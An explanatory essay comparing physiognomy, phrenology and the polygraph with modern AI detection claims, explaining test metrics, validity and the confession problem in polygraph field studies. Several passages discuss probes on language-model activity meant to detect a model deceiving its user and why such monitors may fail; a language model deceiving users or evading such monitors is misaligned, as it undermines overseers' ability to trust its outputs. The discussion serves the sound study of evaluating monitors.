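# What physiognomy, phrenology and the polygraph teach about testing AI detection and prediction claims

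## Physiognomy, phrenology, the polygraph and today's AI detection claims

Physiognomy is the practice of judging a person's character from the face, and phrenology is the practice of judging it from the shape of the skull. The polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person is questioned, and the examiner infers from the recording whether the person is lying. All three have had learned supporters and official users, but they do not have the same standing today. Scientists had abandoned phrenology by the 1840s and physiognomy by the middle of the twentieth century, and neither has regained scientific standing.

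*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review requested by the US Department of Energy, concluded that polygraph tests about one known event can tell lying from truth-telling "well above chance, though well below perfection". It also concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

Developers now make similar claims for AI systems. A detection claim is a claim that an instrument or AI system can tell which people or things have a property nobody can see directly, or which will do something later.

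### Physiognomy

People read faces to tell fortunes before they read them to judge character. An online exhibition on physiognomy and AI from the US National Library of Medicine traces the change to classical Greece, where philosophers and physicians believed in a symmetry between soul and body and turned a kind of divination into a method for judging temperament. By the sixteenth century, physiognomy had a reputation as an occult art. The Italian polymath Giambattista della Porta helped revive it in 1586 with an illustrated book that set human heads beside animal ones.

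Physiognomy's best-known promoter was Johann Caspar Lavater (1741–1801), a Swiss theologian who wrote *Essays on Physiognomy*, lectured, sent letters to newspapers and debated academics. Its rules could be very specific. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* gives examples from a 1902 handbook, which treats a drooping nose as evidence of deceit and an ear squared off at the top as a sign of honesty.

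Cesare Lombroso (1835–1909), an Italian physician, applied the idea to criminology. He held that criminals are born that way, as throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and that features such as a sloping brow or a large jaw identify them. He measured thousands of offenders to support this. The English scholar Francis Galton superimposed portraits of convicts to look for a common criminal face.

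Police forces also took up calipers, but to identify people. Alphonse Bertillon, a French police clerk, filed the measurements of arrested people so that officers could recognise them again. An officer could check whether Bertillon's method had identified the right man, whereas Lombroso was trying to judge what sort of man he was. Face recognition software, which matches a face to a name, differs in the same way from software that is supposed to find a terrorist's character in a stranger's face.

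Galton also brought physiognomy into eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Eugenicists used physiognomy to rate people's intelligence and morality and to decide who should reproduce. Researchers disproved physiognomy's claims, and after the Holocaust its link with eugenics made it repugnant. According to the National Library of Medicine's exhibition gallery *Promising Future, Complex Past*, Lombroso's ideas kept a following until the Second World War, although the American psychologist Samuel Kohs was already discussing the "criminal type" as a dispelled notion in 1923.

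### Phrenology

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician, taught that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that these organs shape the skull, so a trained examiner could judge a person's character by feeling their skull. He counted 27 faculties, including vanity, poetic talent and a tendency to murder. His pupil Johann Gaspar Spurzheim (1776–1832) raised the count to 35 and named the field phrenology.

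Gall and Spurzheim also disagreed about free will, according to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* (Bauerle, 2026). Gall thought that people inherit their organs and act accordingly, while Spurzheim thought that people choose which capacities to display. Spurzheim's version was much easier to sell because a reading of the head could also serve as advice on self-improvement. He took it to Britain after breaking with Gall in 1813, and to the United States in 1832, where he lectured at Yale and Harvard and died the same year.

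George Combe (1788–1858), an Edinburgh lawyer, was phrenology's leading spokesman in Britain. He founded the city's phrenological society in 1820, and his book *The Constitution of Man* (1828) had sold more than 300,000 copies by 1855. An admiring 1831 review of his *A System of Phrenology* credited Gall with discovering phrenology, Spurzheim with improving it and Combe with bringing it to maturity. In America, the brothers Orson and Lorenzo Fowler examined clients' heads and popularized phrenology as a way for people to learn about themselves.

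Followers used phrenology to choose spouses and leaders, and both sides of the argument over slavery used it. The American physician Charles Caldwell examined skulls in the 1830s and concluded that Africans "must have a master". William Cooper Nell, a Black abolitionist, let the Fowlers examine him and reported that they found him "high-minded, dignified". The skulls probably had little influence on either conclusion.

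Scientific opinion turned against phrenology early. Gall and Spurzheim submitted their research to the French National Institute in 1808, and a commission under the naturalist Georges Cuvier approved some of their anatomy but refused to discuss the claimed link between mental organs and bumps on the skull. A reviewer in 1815 called their whole system quackery. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens attacked it with experiments in the 1820s, and by the 1840s phrenology had almost no scientific following.

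Phrenology still had a public following. A March 1846 review of Flourens's *Phrenology Examined* praised him as a worthy opponent and declared, "We are phrenologists; but we desire the truth." The National Library of Medicine dates the end of phrenology's popularity to the twentieth century, so people could pay for readings for more than fifty years after scientists had rejected the practice.

### The polygraph

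William Moulton Marston began studying blood pressure as a sign of deception in 1915, as a graduate student at Harvard. The idea reportedly came from his wife Elizabeth, who noticed that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she was angry or excited. According to historical notes of the National Research Council, he tried during the First World War to interest government scientists in using the method against spies. One of them, John Shepard, raised an objection that critics still make, that so many other kinds of mental or emotional effort would produce the same reactions that it would be practically impossible to judge an individual case.

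In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit Marston's evidence. Its *Frye* ruling made "general acceptance" in the relevant field the usual American test for scientific evidence. Marston later appeared in razor blade advertisements with a lie detector and created the comic-book heroine Wonder Woman, whose magic lasso forces people to tell the truth.

In 1921, John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that continuously recorded blood pressure and breathing. He tried it on a theft in a college sorority and, according to Alder's *The Lie Detectors* (2009), married the victim. Larson published his work in scientific journals and publicly doubted that courts should use such tests. He later regretted the machine, according to a *Smithsonian* magazine article about him.

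His protégé Leonarde Keeler behaved more like a businessman. Keeler patented his machine, controlled who could buy it, and marketed the method to companies and government. In 1946 he began testing the 690 employees of a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear site. Many lost their jobs, and the programme ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion.

Keeler's market for polygraph tests survived the scientists' doubts. According to Ross's *To Tell the Truth* (2022), Americans took about a million employment polygraph tests a year between 1981 and 1988, when Congress barred most private employers from requiring them. The law exempted the government, which still uses the test. The FBI requires every applicant to pass one. According to CP24's *FBI starts using polygraph tests in internal leak investigations* (2025), the bureau confirmed that it was also testing its own employees to find the source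 of leaks.

In 2026 the Pentagon also polygraphed senior officers and civilian employees after news stories about munitions used up in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, treats the tests as a sign of how far the department will go to stop leaks.

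Whether the polygraph deserves this standing depends on the type of test. In a specific-incident test, the examiner asks about one known event, such as a theft, and a question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a definite true answer. In a screening test, the examiner asks many people general questions, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information, and two honest employees may disagree about what counts. The National Research Council committee's favourable finding covers specific-incident tests of people without training in how to beat them. The committee expected screening to be less accurate, and most of the government's own programmes do screening.

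### The same pattern in AI claims

Lavater's physiognomy, Gall's phrenology and Keeler's polygraph follow the same steps. An examiner observes an outward sign, such as the shape of a jaw, a bump on the skull or a rise in blood pressure, and infers something hidden, such as a criminal nature, vanity or a lie. Someone then uses that inference to decide what happens to the person.

The pattern is not wrong in itself. A doctor who infers a tumour from a shadow on an X-ray and orders surgery also follows it, but has a great deal of evidence for the inference, which Lavater lacked. An AI system's resemblance to an old pseudoscience is therefore a reason to ask for the evidence, not proof that there is none.

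The AI claims closest to physiognomy concern still photographs. Researchers typically train a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to tell apart two sets of faces, such as those of gay and heterosexual men. Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, lists published work of this kind on sexual orientation, personality, political orientation, autism and criminality, and classifies much of it as physiognomy and Lombroso's criminology. The Israeli company Faception sells software meant to identify people with a high IQ, professional poker players and terrorists by scanning faces in video.

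A second group of AI systems, known as affective computing, assigns emotions to passing facial expressions, which makes it closer to the polygraph than to phrenology. Its developers hope to use it to screen for mood disorders and assess pain in infants, and some have proposed monitoring employees' emotions all day by webcam.

Others try to detect lying. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes AVATAR, a University of Arizona kiosk that gave travellers a credibility score based on face, voice and body language, and Silent Talker, a British system that tracks about 40 channels of movement, such as blinking and head angle. The European Union funded a trial of technology derived from Silent Talker on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The American military has also shown interest. Sternstein (2026) reports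 in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that critics say AI scanning of speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and will compound errors.

Claims about AI authorship are based on texts rather than bodies. Teachers and publishers can buy software that scores how likely it is that a chatbot wrote a passage. The outward sign is the wording, for instance how predictable each word is given the words before it. The hidden fact is who, or what, wrote the passage, and the decision may be whether to accuse a student of cheating.

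The newest kind of claim is about detecting deception by AI systems themselves. Researchers examine the internal activity of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to try to tell when it is deceiving its user. This activity consists of the numbers the model computes to produce each word. One common method is to train a small classifier, or probe, on the activity that accompanies honest and dishonest answers, then apply it to new answers. A developer could use the probe's score to block an answer or withhold a model from release. The method resembles the polygraph, but a researcher can record every number the model computes, which is far more access than a polygraph examiner has to a nervous system.

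### How testers score a detection claim

To test any of these claims, somebody must already have the right answers for a set of cases, obtained independently of the test. These answers are called the ground truth. In a hypothetical lie test of 100 people, for example, the tester already knows which 20 are lying.

| | Lying | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
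| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 16 of 20 liars, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags, here 8 of 80 truthful people, or 10 percent. The base rate is the share of people tested who have the target condition, here 20 of 100, or 20 percent.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 16 of 24, or about 67 percent. People often mistake it for sensitivity, the share of liars an agency can expect the test to catch. Positive predictive value matters to someone who has just failed the test, since one in three people who fail told the truth.

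The percentage of correct results is a poor summary, though it is the most natural one. The test got 88 of 100 people right, but calling everybody truthful would get 80 right and catch no liars. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of true cases and the share of non-cases that a test gets right. The test's balanced accuracy is 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for calling everybody truthful.

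Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. With a stricter threshold, the same test might flag only 10 of the liars and 2 of the truthful people. It would wrongly flag fewer truthful people but miss more liars, and no threshold avoids that trade-off. The National Research Council committee found little awareness among American polygraph agencies that the threshold was a choice.

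Sensitivity and the false positive rate both change with the threshold, so the committee compared tests by a single figure, the accuracy index. This is the area under the curve formed by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. An index of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An index of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen liar will score higher than a randomly chosen truthful person eight times in ten, not that the test is right about 80 percent of people.

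Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result, whether on repeated testing of one person or when different examiners score the same chart. Courts use the word more broadly, to mean trustworthiness. A McGill Office for Science and Society article describes a face-reading app that matched its writer's neutral expression to a bear, then matched him to a horse when he smiled in the same clothes and light. Reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because two phrenologists with the same chart might agree perfectly about a bump and both be wrong about the man.

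Criterion validity is how well test results agree with the ground truth. The table above gives a small example of measuring it. Criterion validity is usually called predictive validity when the event comes after the test, as when an employer tries to predict which applicants will leak secrets.

Construct validity is evidence that a test measures what it is named for. One theory of the polygraph is that lying causes mental arousal, which causes bodily arousal, which the instrument records. Each step needs its own evidence. If fear of a false accusation produces the same trace as a lie, the theory fails at its first step, however well the machine records sweat. The committee thought that both kinds of validity matter, because good results show that a test worked on the people who took it, and a theory supported by evidence gives some reason to expect that it will work on others.

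Incremental validity is what a test adds to the information already available. An agency that screens staff also has background checks and questionnaires, so a polygraph that flagged only people they had already caught would add nothing. The committee treated incremental validity as a question about whether to use the polygraph, separate from whether the polygraph is valid, because an accurate test can still be redundant.

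## Why an outward sign should reveal a hidden trait

Inferring vanity from a bump on the skull, or a lie from sweating, assumes that the hidden thing causes the visible one through a series of steps. If any step is false, the inference fails. Phrenologists described their steps in some detail, so theirs are the easiest to check.

### Phrenology's premises

Combe based his argument in *Elements of Phrenology* on four premises: the mind has separate faculties, such as benevolence or a sense of colour; each faculty has its own organ in the brain; a larger organ means a stronger faculty, other things being equal; and the skull follows the shape of the brain.

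Combe had respectable reasons for believing that the brain has separate organs for different mental powers. A fine painter may have little talent for music. Some kinds of insanity damage one mental power and spare the rest, and a brain injury can change a man's temper while leaving his intellect intact. Combe thought none of this could happen if the whole brain took part in every mental function.

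He was partly right, because particular regions of the brain do have particular mental functions, and some of phrenology's critics were wrong to reject that idea. Flourens found no sign of it in his experiments, and according to Bauerle his work almost silenced the idea for nearly forty years. Then Paul Broca, Carl Wernicke and David Ferrier identified areas for language, movement, sensation and vision.

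Broca's and Wernicke's discoveries did not support Gall's map. Gall had begun by noticing that schoolfellows who memorized easily had prominent eyes, and later phrenologists put the organ of language below the eye. Broca and Wernicke found the language areas roughly around the ear. Gall placed the tendency to murder above the ears because he noticed a prominence there in carnivorous animals, a student who liked torturing animals, a public executioner and a butcher. He seems not to have counted gentle people with the same prominence, or murderers without it.

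The premise about size has also survived in a limited form. Neuroscientists accept many links between the shape of the brain and what people do, and one well-known study found differences in taxi drivers' hippocampus, a structure involved in navigation. But phrenologists couldn't see a living client's brain, so they relied on the skull. Combe excluded children, the sick and anyone past middle life because their skulls might not match their brains, and he admitted that the frontal sinus, a cavity in the bone above the nose, made several organs uncertain. For other heads, he put the mismatch between the inner and outer surfaces of the skull at an eighth of an inch at most, but by his own figures a large and a small organ of intellect differed by only a quarter of an inch.

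### How phrenologists explained away misfits

Combe said that if anyone could show him a single vigorous faculty with a deficient organ, he was "ready to give up at once any organ so disproved". That is a good scientific promise, but the rest of his book makes it very hard to hold him to it.

The painter Raphael, for example, had a larger organ of Destructiveness than Gordon, who had murdered a pedlar boy. Combe replied that an organ's size matters only relative to the others in the same head. Raphael's moral and intellectual organs were large too, and they kept his Destructiveness in check, leaving him with a certain warmth of temper. If the proportions had not fitted Raphael's character either, Combe could have cited the quality of the brain, which he judged from signs such as hair colour and plumpness, or how much exercise the organ had received.

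Combe could use phrenology itself to explain disagreement between phrenologists. He and Spurzheim never settled what organ number 3 did. Combe observed that this organ was remarkably small in Spurzheim's head, and concluded that Spurzheim had never understood its effects. A phrenologist could likewise explain why some students had trouble finding the organs, since those students might lack the organs needed for the task.

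Combe could not measure brain quality or restraint before he knew how a person had behaved. With so many adjustments available afterwards, he could have made Raphael's skull fit the theory whether Raphael had been a saint or a murderer. Each of his excuses is reasonable on its own, since muscles of equal size do differ in strength and plenty of sound science uses the phrase "other things being equal".

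### The 2018 test

Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, were the first to test phrenology on a large scale with modern methods. They used software to trace the outer surface of each head in brain scans of 5,724 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. After lining up the heads, they calculated how sharply the scalp curved at 40,962 points, smoothing the result over about half the width of a fingertip.

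The researchers then looked in the Biobank records for something to represent each of Gall's 27 faculties, and found candidates for 23. They used number of sexual partners for the impulse to propagation, beef eating for the tendency to murder, and being a lawyer for combativeness. As a joke about themselves, they used being a scientist for cunning.

For each faculty, Parker Jones and colleagues tested whether the curvature at any point on the head rose or fell with the chosen measure, after allowing for age and sex. They also corrected for the number of points tested, because about 2,000 of the 40,962 points would otherwise pass the usual one-in-twenty standard of significance by chance alone. After the correction, no point passed for any faculty, and they concluded that an accurate phrenological bust would be blank.

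They tested the link between brain and skull separately, by comparing the curvature of the scalp with the amount of folded brain surface underneath. The paper reports that the strongest effect explained .025 percent of the variation and left 97.5 percent unexplained, so one of the figures must be wrong, but even 2.5 percent would be useless to a phrenologist. The effect was also mostly around the face, where it was probably an artefact.

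The null result on the faculties is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers dropped twelve of the 23 faculties, mainly because too few participants had the relevant jobs, and they chose the stand-ins "in a spirit of *mirth*". Eating beef, for example, stood in for a leaning towards murder, but a person can eat beef daily without any such leaning, so the missing correlation is weak evidence about murder. Combe would also have objected that many of the participants, who were between 45 and 78, were past the age at which he considered skull readings reliable. He told students to judge the whole size of an organ, since a large one among large neighbours makes no bump. The comparison of brain and scalp is more damaging, because it does not depend on the joke measures and every reading of a head needs a link between the two. But the researchers had to assume that more folded surface means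 more pressure on the skull.

They also pointed out that good nutrition in childhood might both raise intelligence scores and help the skull grow. A study could then find a real correlation between head shape and intelligence even if no mental organ had ever pushed on bone. Any later detection claim could likewise rest on a real correlation that has a different cause from the one proposed.

### The polygraph's comparison question test

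A polygraph examiner assumes that lying causes mental arousal, which causes bodily arousal that the chart records. According to the National Research Council, the examiner also has to assume that nothing else in the test produces the same mental state, and that the scoring isolates the part of the reaction caused by deception.

Some people sweat much more than others, so examiners can't rely on the raw size of a reaction and instead compare each person's reactions to different questions. The oldest format mixes questions about the crime with neutral ones such as "Is today Friday?" An innocent suspect can easily tell which questions could incriminate them, so a stronger reaction to those questions proves little.

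The comparison question test is meant to fix this. Suppose money has disappeared from an office and an examiner is testing a clerk. In an interview before the test, the examiner prepares comparison questions about other misconduct, for example whether, before he was 18, the clerk ever stole from someone who trusted him. The examiner expects almost anyone to lie in answer, or at least to worry about the question. In a variant, the examiner tells the clerk to lie. With the sensors attached, the examiner then asks these questions along with the relevant one, "Did you take the money?", and compares the reactions.

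The theory is that a guilty clerk fears the relevant question most, while an innocent clerk, who is telling the truth about the money, is at least as troubled by the comparison question. The table shows these two cases and one that the theory leaves out.

| Clerk | Stronger reaction | Examiner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Took the money and denies it | Question about the money | Lying |
| Innocent, more worried about the old theft | Question about the old theft | Truthful |
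| Innocent, afraid of losing his job over the money | Question about the money | Lying |

A guilty clerk and a frightened innocent one produce the same polygraph pattern. An innocent person could plausibly be more afraid of a question that could cost him his job than of one about his schooldays. The examiner is supposed to prevent this through skilled interviewing, but that has to work on every innocent person, including one who expects to be accused.

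Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why lying should produce a larger physical reaction than telling the truth, but these do not settle the question. One theory is that the urge to tell the truth and the urge to hide it cause a larger reaction together than either does alone. The National Research Council committee pointed out that an innocent person in conflict with an examiner who keeps doubting him might react in the same way. People also react when they say nothing in reply to a question, which is hard to explain if the reaction depends on an urge to answer truthfully. The committee found that researchers had not investigated any of these theories in detail for polygraph tests.

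The psychologist Iacono (2001) argues in *Forensic "Lie Detection"* that the polygraph's assumptions are implausible, bias the test against innocent people and make it easy for guilty people to beat. Nelson (2015), on the examiners' side, disagrees. *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing* reviews the published research and offers a physiological and psychological basis for the test. The test's defenders can fairly say that a frightened innocent person might react like a liar, and that only data can show how often this happens. But a good average score in a laboratory, where nobody's job is at stake, cannot show whether a reaction means lying or fear.

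### The concealed information test

Another kind of polygraph test, the concealed information test, avoids most of this problem because it looks for knowledge of the crime rather than for lies. The examiner asks about details that only somebody involved would know, for example by asking one at a time whether the victim's dress was red, yellow or blue. A person who was there should react most to the true colour, because people react involuntarily to information that is significant to them.

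An innocent suspect may be terrified, but he does not know which colour of dress is the right one. His fear should affect all three questions alike, so he has about a one-in-three chance of reacting most to the right colour. If the examiner has four such sets of questions, an innocent person has about one chance in 81 of reacting most to the true detail in all four. We cannot make a similar calculation for the comparison question test, because nobody knows in advance how strongly an innocent person will react to an accusation of theft compared with a question about an old embarrassment.

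The reasoning holds only if the false details are as plausible as the true ones and the suspect has not learned the answer from a newspaper or an earlier interrogation. An investigator can check both conditions. Even then, the result supports only the conclusion that the suspect recognises the dress, which a bystander who found the body would too. The test also needs a known event, so an agency with no particular incident to ask about cannot use it to screen its staff for spies.

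The National Research Council committee found the similarities between the two polygraph formats more striking than their differences. Both measure the same bodily responses, and many things besides lying or hidden knowledge affect those responses. The concealed information test still has the stronger rationale, because its design deals with the most obvious of these other influences, fear of being accused.

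After almost a century of research, the polygraph still lacked evidence to explain why its readings should reveal deception. The National Research Council reported in 2003 that it had "not found any serious effort at construct validation of polygraph testing". It called the theoretical rationale quite weak, especially the idea that relevant and comparison questions cause different degrees of fear. Polygraph researchers had worked in relative isolation from the sciences that might have helped them. The committee based its favourable view of specific-incident tests on studies of how often the results were right.

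### Reading emotion from the face

Emotion recognition software depends on a similar chain: a person feels an emotion, the emotion produces a typical expression, and a camera records it. The psychologist Paul Ekman provided most of the scientific support. From the 1960s, he and his collaborators showed photographs of faces to people around the world and asked them to match the faces to emotions such as anger, fear and happiness. People in different cultures largely agreed, and Ekman concluded that a few basic emotions have universal expressions. He also argued that a face can reveal when someone's feelings differ from what they profess, a claim that interested security agencies.

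When people agree that a photograph shows an angry face, their agreement shows that they share ideas about what anger looks like, much as two phrenologists may agree because they use the same chart. The claim that a machine can read emotion needs evidence that angry people usually make that face and that other people usually do not.

*Suspect AI* (Wright, 2020) summarises the three main criticisms in a major 2019 review of that evidence by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. People do not reliably express a given emotion with the same facial movements, no set of movements belongs to one emotion alone, and researchers have not sufficiently documented the effects of culture and context. A program that treats a scowl as anger will therefore miss angry people who do not scowl and flag people who scowl for other reasons, and its error rates measured in one country may not hold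 in another.

The review does not rule out that faces carry some information. Friends read each other's faces well enough, but they also know what has just happened and how the other person usually looks. A program given only the face lacks that context. It may detect smiles quite well but have no good way to tell whether the person is happy, and its developers could honestly advertise that it detects smiles.

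The US Transportation Security Administration has acted on the stronger claim. From 2007 it spent $900 million on a programme for spotting suspicious passengers by their behaviour, which used some of Ekman's techniques. Two government bodies judged the programme ineffective in 2013. It covered more than facial expressions, so its failure is only indirect evidence about software that reads faces.

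Vibraimage, developed by a Russian company, scores people from tiny head movements in video rather than from their expressions. Managers at its Japanese distributor told Wright that a security company had used it at the 2016 G7 summit. When Wright tried it, he scored 52.4 for aggression, slightly above the normal range of 20 to 50, and a director told him that he was potentially a very aggressive person and probably did not know it. The director also said that some people score high on neuroticism the first time.

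Those remarks resemble Combe's. If Wright had agreed that he was aggressive, that would have confirmed the score, but his disagreement would not have counted against it, since he might be aggressive without knowing it. It is also unclear what finding would show that his charm was really 60. Barrett and colleagues could at least test the claim that a scowl means anger, but a tester of vibraimage would first have to find out what its scores are supposed to measure.

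### Whether an accurate predictor needs a theory

Some defenders of machine learning argue that a program needs no theory behind it as long as it is right about new cases. Sublime calls this the "theory-free" argument and objects that its proponents mistake correlation for cause. In medicine, for instance, diseases cause symptoms, but a neural network trained on patient records predicts the disease as if the symptoms determined it.

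This objection is too strong as a case against prediction. Wet streets are good evidence of rain even though they don't cause it. Doctors also reason backwards from symptom to disease. Sublime does not dispute that these programs find real correlations, and a correlation is enough if the only goal is to forecast, for as long as the correlation holds.

The National Research Council committee accepted a version of the reply, saying that a set of bodily measures might prove accurate enough to be useful in certain settings even without strong support for the underlying theory. For example, it is reasonable for a company to run an email spam filter without a theory of spam, because the filter handles the same kind of mail every day, users quickly report its mistakes, and the company can retrain it when spammers change their wording. The filter also doesn't assess the spammer's character.

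Most of the detection claims in dispute do not have these advantages. They usually claim to detect something beyond the result they were tested on, and that further claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a program could pick out convicted criminals from photographs better than chance. Criminals might be born with different faces, as Lombroso thought. People with certain faces might meet suspicion all their lives, and some might turn to crime as a result. Or police and juries might be quicker to arrest and convict people with those faces. The program would be equally accurate in all three cases, but only in the first would it be detecting a criminal nature. In the last it would be detecting the prejudice of police and juries, and a police force that used it would add to that prejudice.

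Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, argues that no stable, accepted theory of physiognomy has ever emerged, and that this absence allows the experiments to continue. Galton's search for a common criminal face failed in the 1870s because the supposedly criminal features disappeared from his composite portraits, leaving what he called the common humanity in all the convicts. Later researchers repeated the experiment with new cameras, new statistics and new biological explanations. Without a definite theory for a failed experiment to count against, researchers who are only looking for correlations can always try again with more data.

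A theory also gives grounds for trusting a test in cases that nobody has tried. The National Research Council committee illustrated this with airport X-ray machines. Engineers understand how different materials show up in an X-ray image, so they have some grounds for predicting whether the machine will reveal a weapon hidden in a new way. In polygraph studies, volunteers usually commit a mock crime and lie about it. The committee said that good results in these studies don't show what would happen with a real crime, a coached suspect or a different examiner.

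More studies could answer some of those questions, but researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of undetected spies. These are the people a security agency most wants to catch, and they have the strongest motive to learn how to beat the test. The inference is even weaker for job applicants, because the agency uses answers about one kind of past conduct, such as drug use, to predict a different kind of future conduct, such as leaking secrets. The National Research Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory connecting the two.

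A probe for deception in a language model raises the same difficulty. If researchers train the probe on a model they have instructed to lie, it may learn to recognise deception, or only the pattern of activity when a model follows an instruction to say something false. A probe that had learned either one would do very well on similar examples, but only one that had learned to recognise deception would work on a model that deceives its user without being told to, which is the case the developer cares about. Unlike polygraph examiners, researchers can alter the activity that the probe measures and see whether the model's answers become more or less honest, which gives them evidence about the mechanism as well as the probe's accuracy.

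## Knowing the right answer for the cases used in a test

To find out whether a probe recognises deception or only obedience to an instruction, researchers need examples in which they know that a model was deceiving someone. Polygraph researchers similarly need suspects whose guilt or innocence they know. A test's accuracy is only the share of cases in which its result matched the answer researchers accepted as correct. If some of those answers are wrong, or if the test helped to decide which cases got an answer, the accuracy figure will be wrong. Adding more cases of the same kind will not correct it.

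In laboratory tests of the polygraph, researchers know who is lying because they tell some volunteers to steal a wallet and others not to. Police usually use the polygraph because they don't know who is lying. According to *Skeptical Inquirer* (2005), one examiner told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". That may well have been true, because the other evidence in such cases is usually weak and investigators who trust the result seldom check it.

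### The confession problem

Researchers who study polygraph tests in real criminal cases commonly use confessions as the ground truth. If one suspect confesses, they count that person as guilty and may count the other suspects in the case as innocent. An examiner who does not know the outcome then rescores the charts, and the researchers compare those verdicts with the confessions.

The polygraph result influences which cases have a confession, so confessions aren't the independent check they appear to be. Examiners interrogate people who fail, and guilty people rarely confess without an interrogation. To see how much this can matter, suppose police have 100 thefts with two suspects each, one guilty and one innocent. The polygraph is worthless, and a coin toss decides which of the two fails. The examiner interrogates whoever fails. Guilty suspects always confess under interrogation, and innocent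 ones never do.

| Who fails | Cases | Outcome of interrogation | Test results researchers can verify | Verified results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guilty suspect | 50 | Confession | 100 | 100 |
| The innocent suspect | 50 | No confession | 0 | None to count |

In the 50 cases with a confession, researchers find 50 thieves who all failed and 50 innocent people who all passed, so the test appears to be 100 percent accurate. But it was right about only 100 of the 200 suspects. Its 100 mistakes are all in the other 50 cases, where the innocent person failed, the thief passed and nobody confessed. Rescoring the charts would not reveal the problem, because examiners rarely disagree about a chart. Iacono reports that when examiners blindly rescored 267 Canadian police charts, their agreement with the original scores was .93, where 1 is perfect.

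*Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), an article in the American Polygraph Association's journal, traces an argument of this kind to a 1991 publication by Iacono. It objects that he seems to have worked backwards, choosing assumptions that would make a worthless test look accurate. The assumptions do affect the result. If a separate coin toss decided each suspect's result, both suspects in a case could fail, and the guilty one's confession would then show that the test was wrong about the innocent one. Among verified cases, the test would still appear to be right about every guilty suspect, but about only half of the innocent ones. The example shows that a worthless test can score very well when confessions decide which cases count, though it is not evidence that the polygraph is worthless.

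The National Research Council gives a milder example, with a test that works fairly well. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail and 100 pass. Police get confessions from 60 of those who fail (30 percent) and 10 of those who pass (10 percent). A researcher relying on confessions sees 70 guilty suspects, 60 of whom failed, and reports a sensitivity of 86 percent when the true figure is 67 percent. If the true figure were 80 percent, the researcher would report 92 percent.

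Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. A doctor who orders a biopsy only after a positive scan will seldom discover the tumours that the scan missed. False confessions would distort the polygraph figures further, since an innocent person who fails and then confesses would count as a correct result. Studies of the concealed information test face the same problem. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports only two published field studies of the test's validity, and says one likely reason is that confessions depend on test results.

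An examiner's prior knowledge of a case can also contaminate the result. If he has heard that a clerk had the only key to the safe, he may ask about the missing money in a different tone, and the clerk may react more strongly because he senses the suspicion. The result then matches the other evidence partly because that evidence influenced the test. The National Research Council committee compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Having a second examiner rescore the chart without knowing the case doesn't remove the effect, because the chart already records the stronger reaction. The committee cited this effect and the reliance on confessions as reasons to think its pooled accuracy figures were too high for real investigations.

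### Patrick and Iacono's field study

Patrick and Iacono tried to avoid the confession problem in a 1991 study of police cases from Vancouver, Canada. They looked for cases in which the polygraph test had not led to a confession, then searched the police files for evidence that had turned up later. Of 402 possible cases, they found 89 in which they considered the truth as certain as it could be. The suspect was innocent in 37 of these and guilty in 52. Some of the innocent suspects were cleared when someone who had never taken a polygraph test confessed.

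Examiners who rescored the charts blind correctly classified only 57 percent of the innocent suspects and 98 percent of the guilty ones. Iacono does not accept the 98 percent as an estimate of the polygraph's accuracy, because the police generally stopped investigating once a suspect had failed, even without a confession, and so rarely found new evidence about that suspect. Separate coin tosses would produce roughly these percentages in the invented example. So would a genuine test with a low threshold, which catches nearly all the guilty and many innocent people.

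Honts, a polygraph researcher who defends the test, argued that Patrick and Iacono had labelled some results wrongly. One suspect had failed on the question "Did you steal the diamond ring?" He denied stealing it, but admitted that his brother had stolen it and that he had sold it himself. Patrick and Iacono counted the failed test as an error, since he was not the thief. Honts said the man had meant to deceive the examiner about the theft, so the test was right. Both sides agree on the facts of the case but disagree about what the polygraph is supposed to detect, and two studies that settled this question differently could report different accuracy from the same charts.

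Honts also repeated part of the study with a smaller set of cases and found much higher accuracy for innocent suspects. He suggested that the Vancouver result was an outlier.

The fullest reply is *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, by Krapohl, Shull and Ryan. Krapohl and Ryan worked for the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, and Shull had headed the FBI's polygraph unit. They disputed Iacono's claim that examiners usually stop testing once somebody fails, saying that in the federal government, investigators and prosecutors decide whom to test and know that a crime may have more than one culprit.

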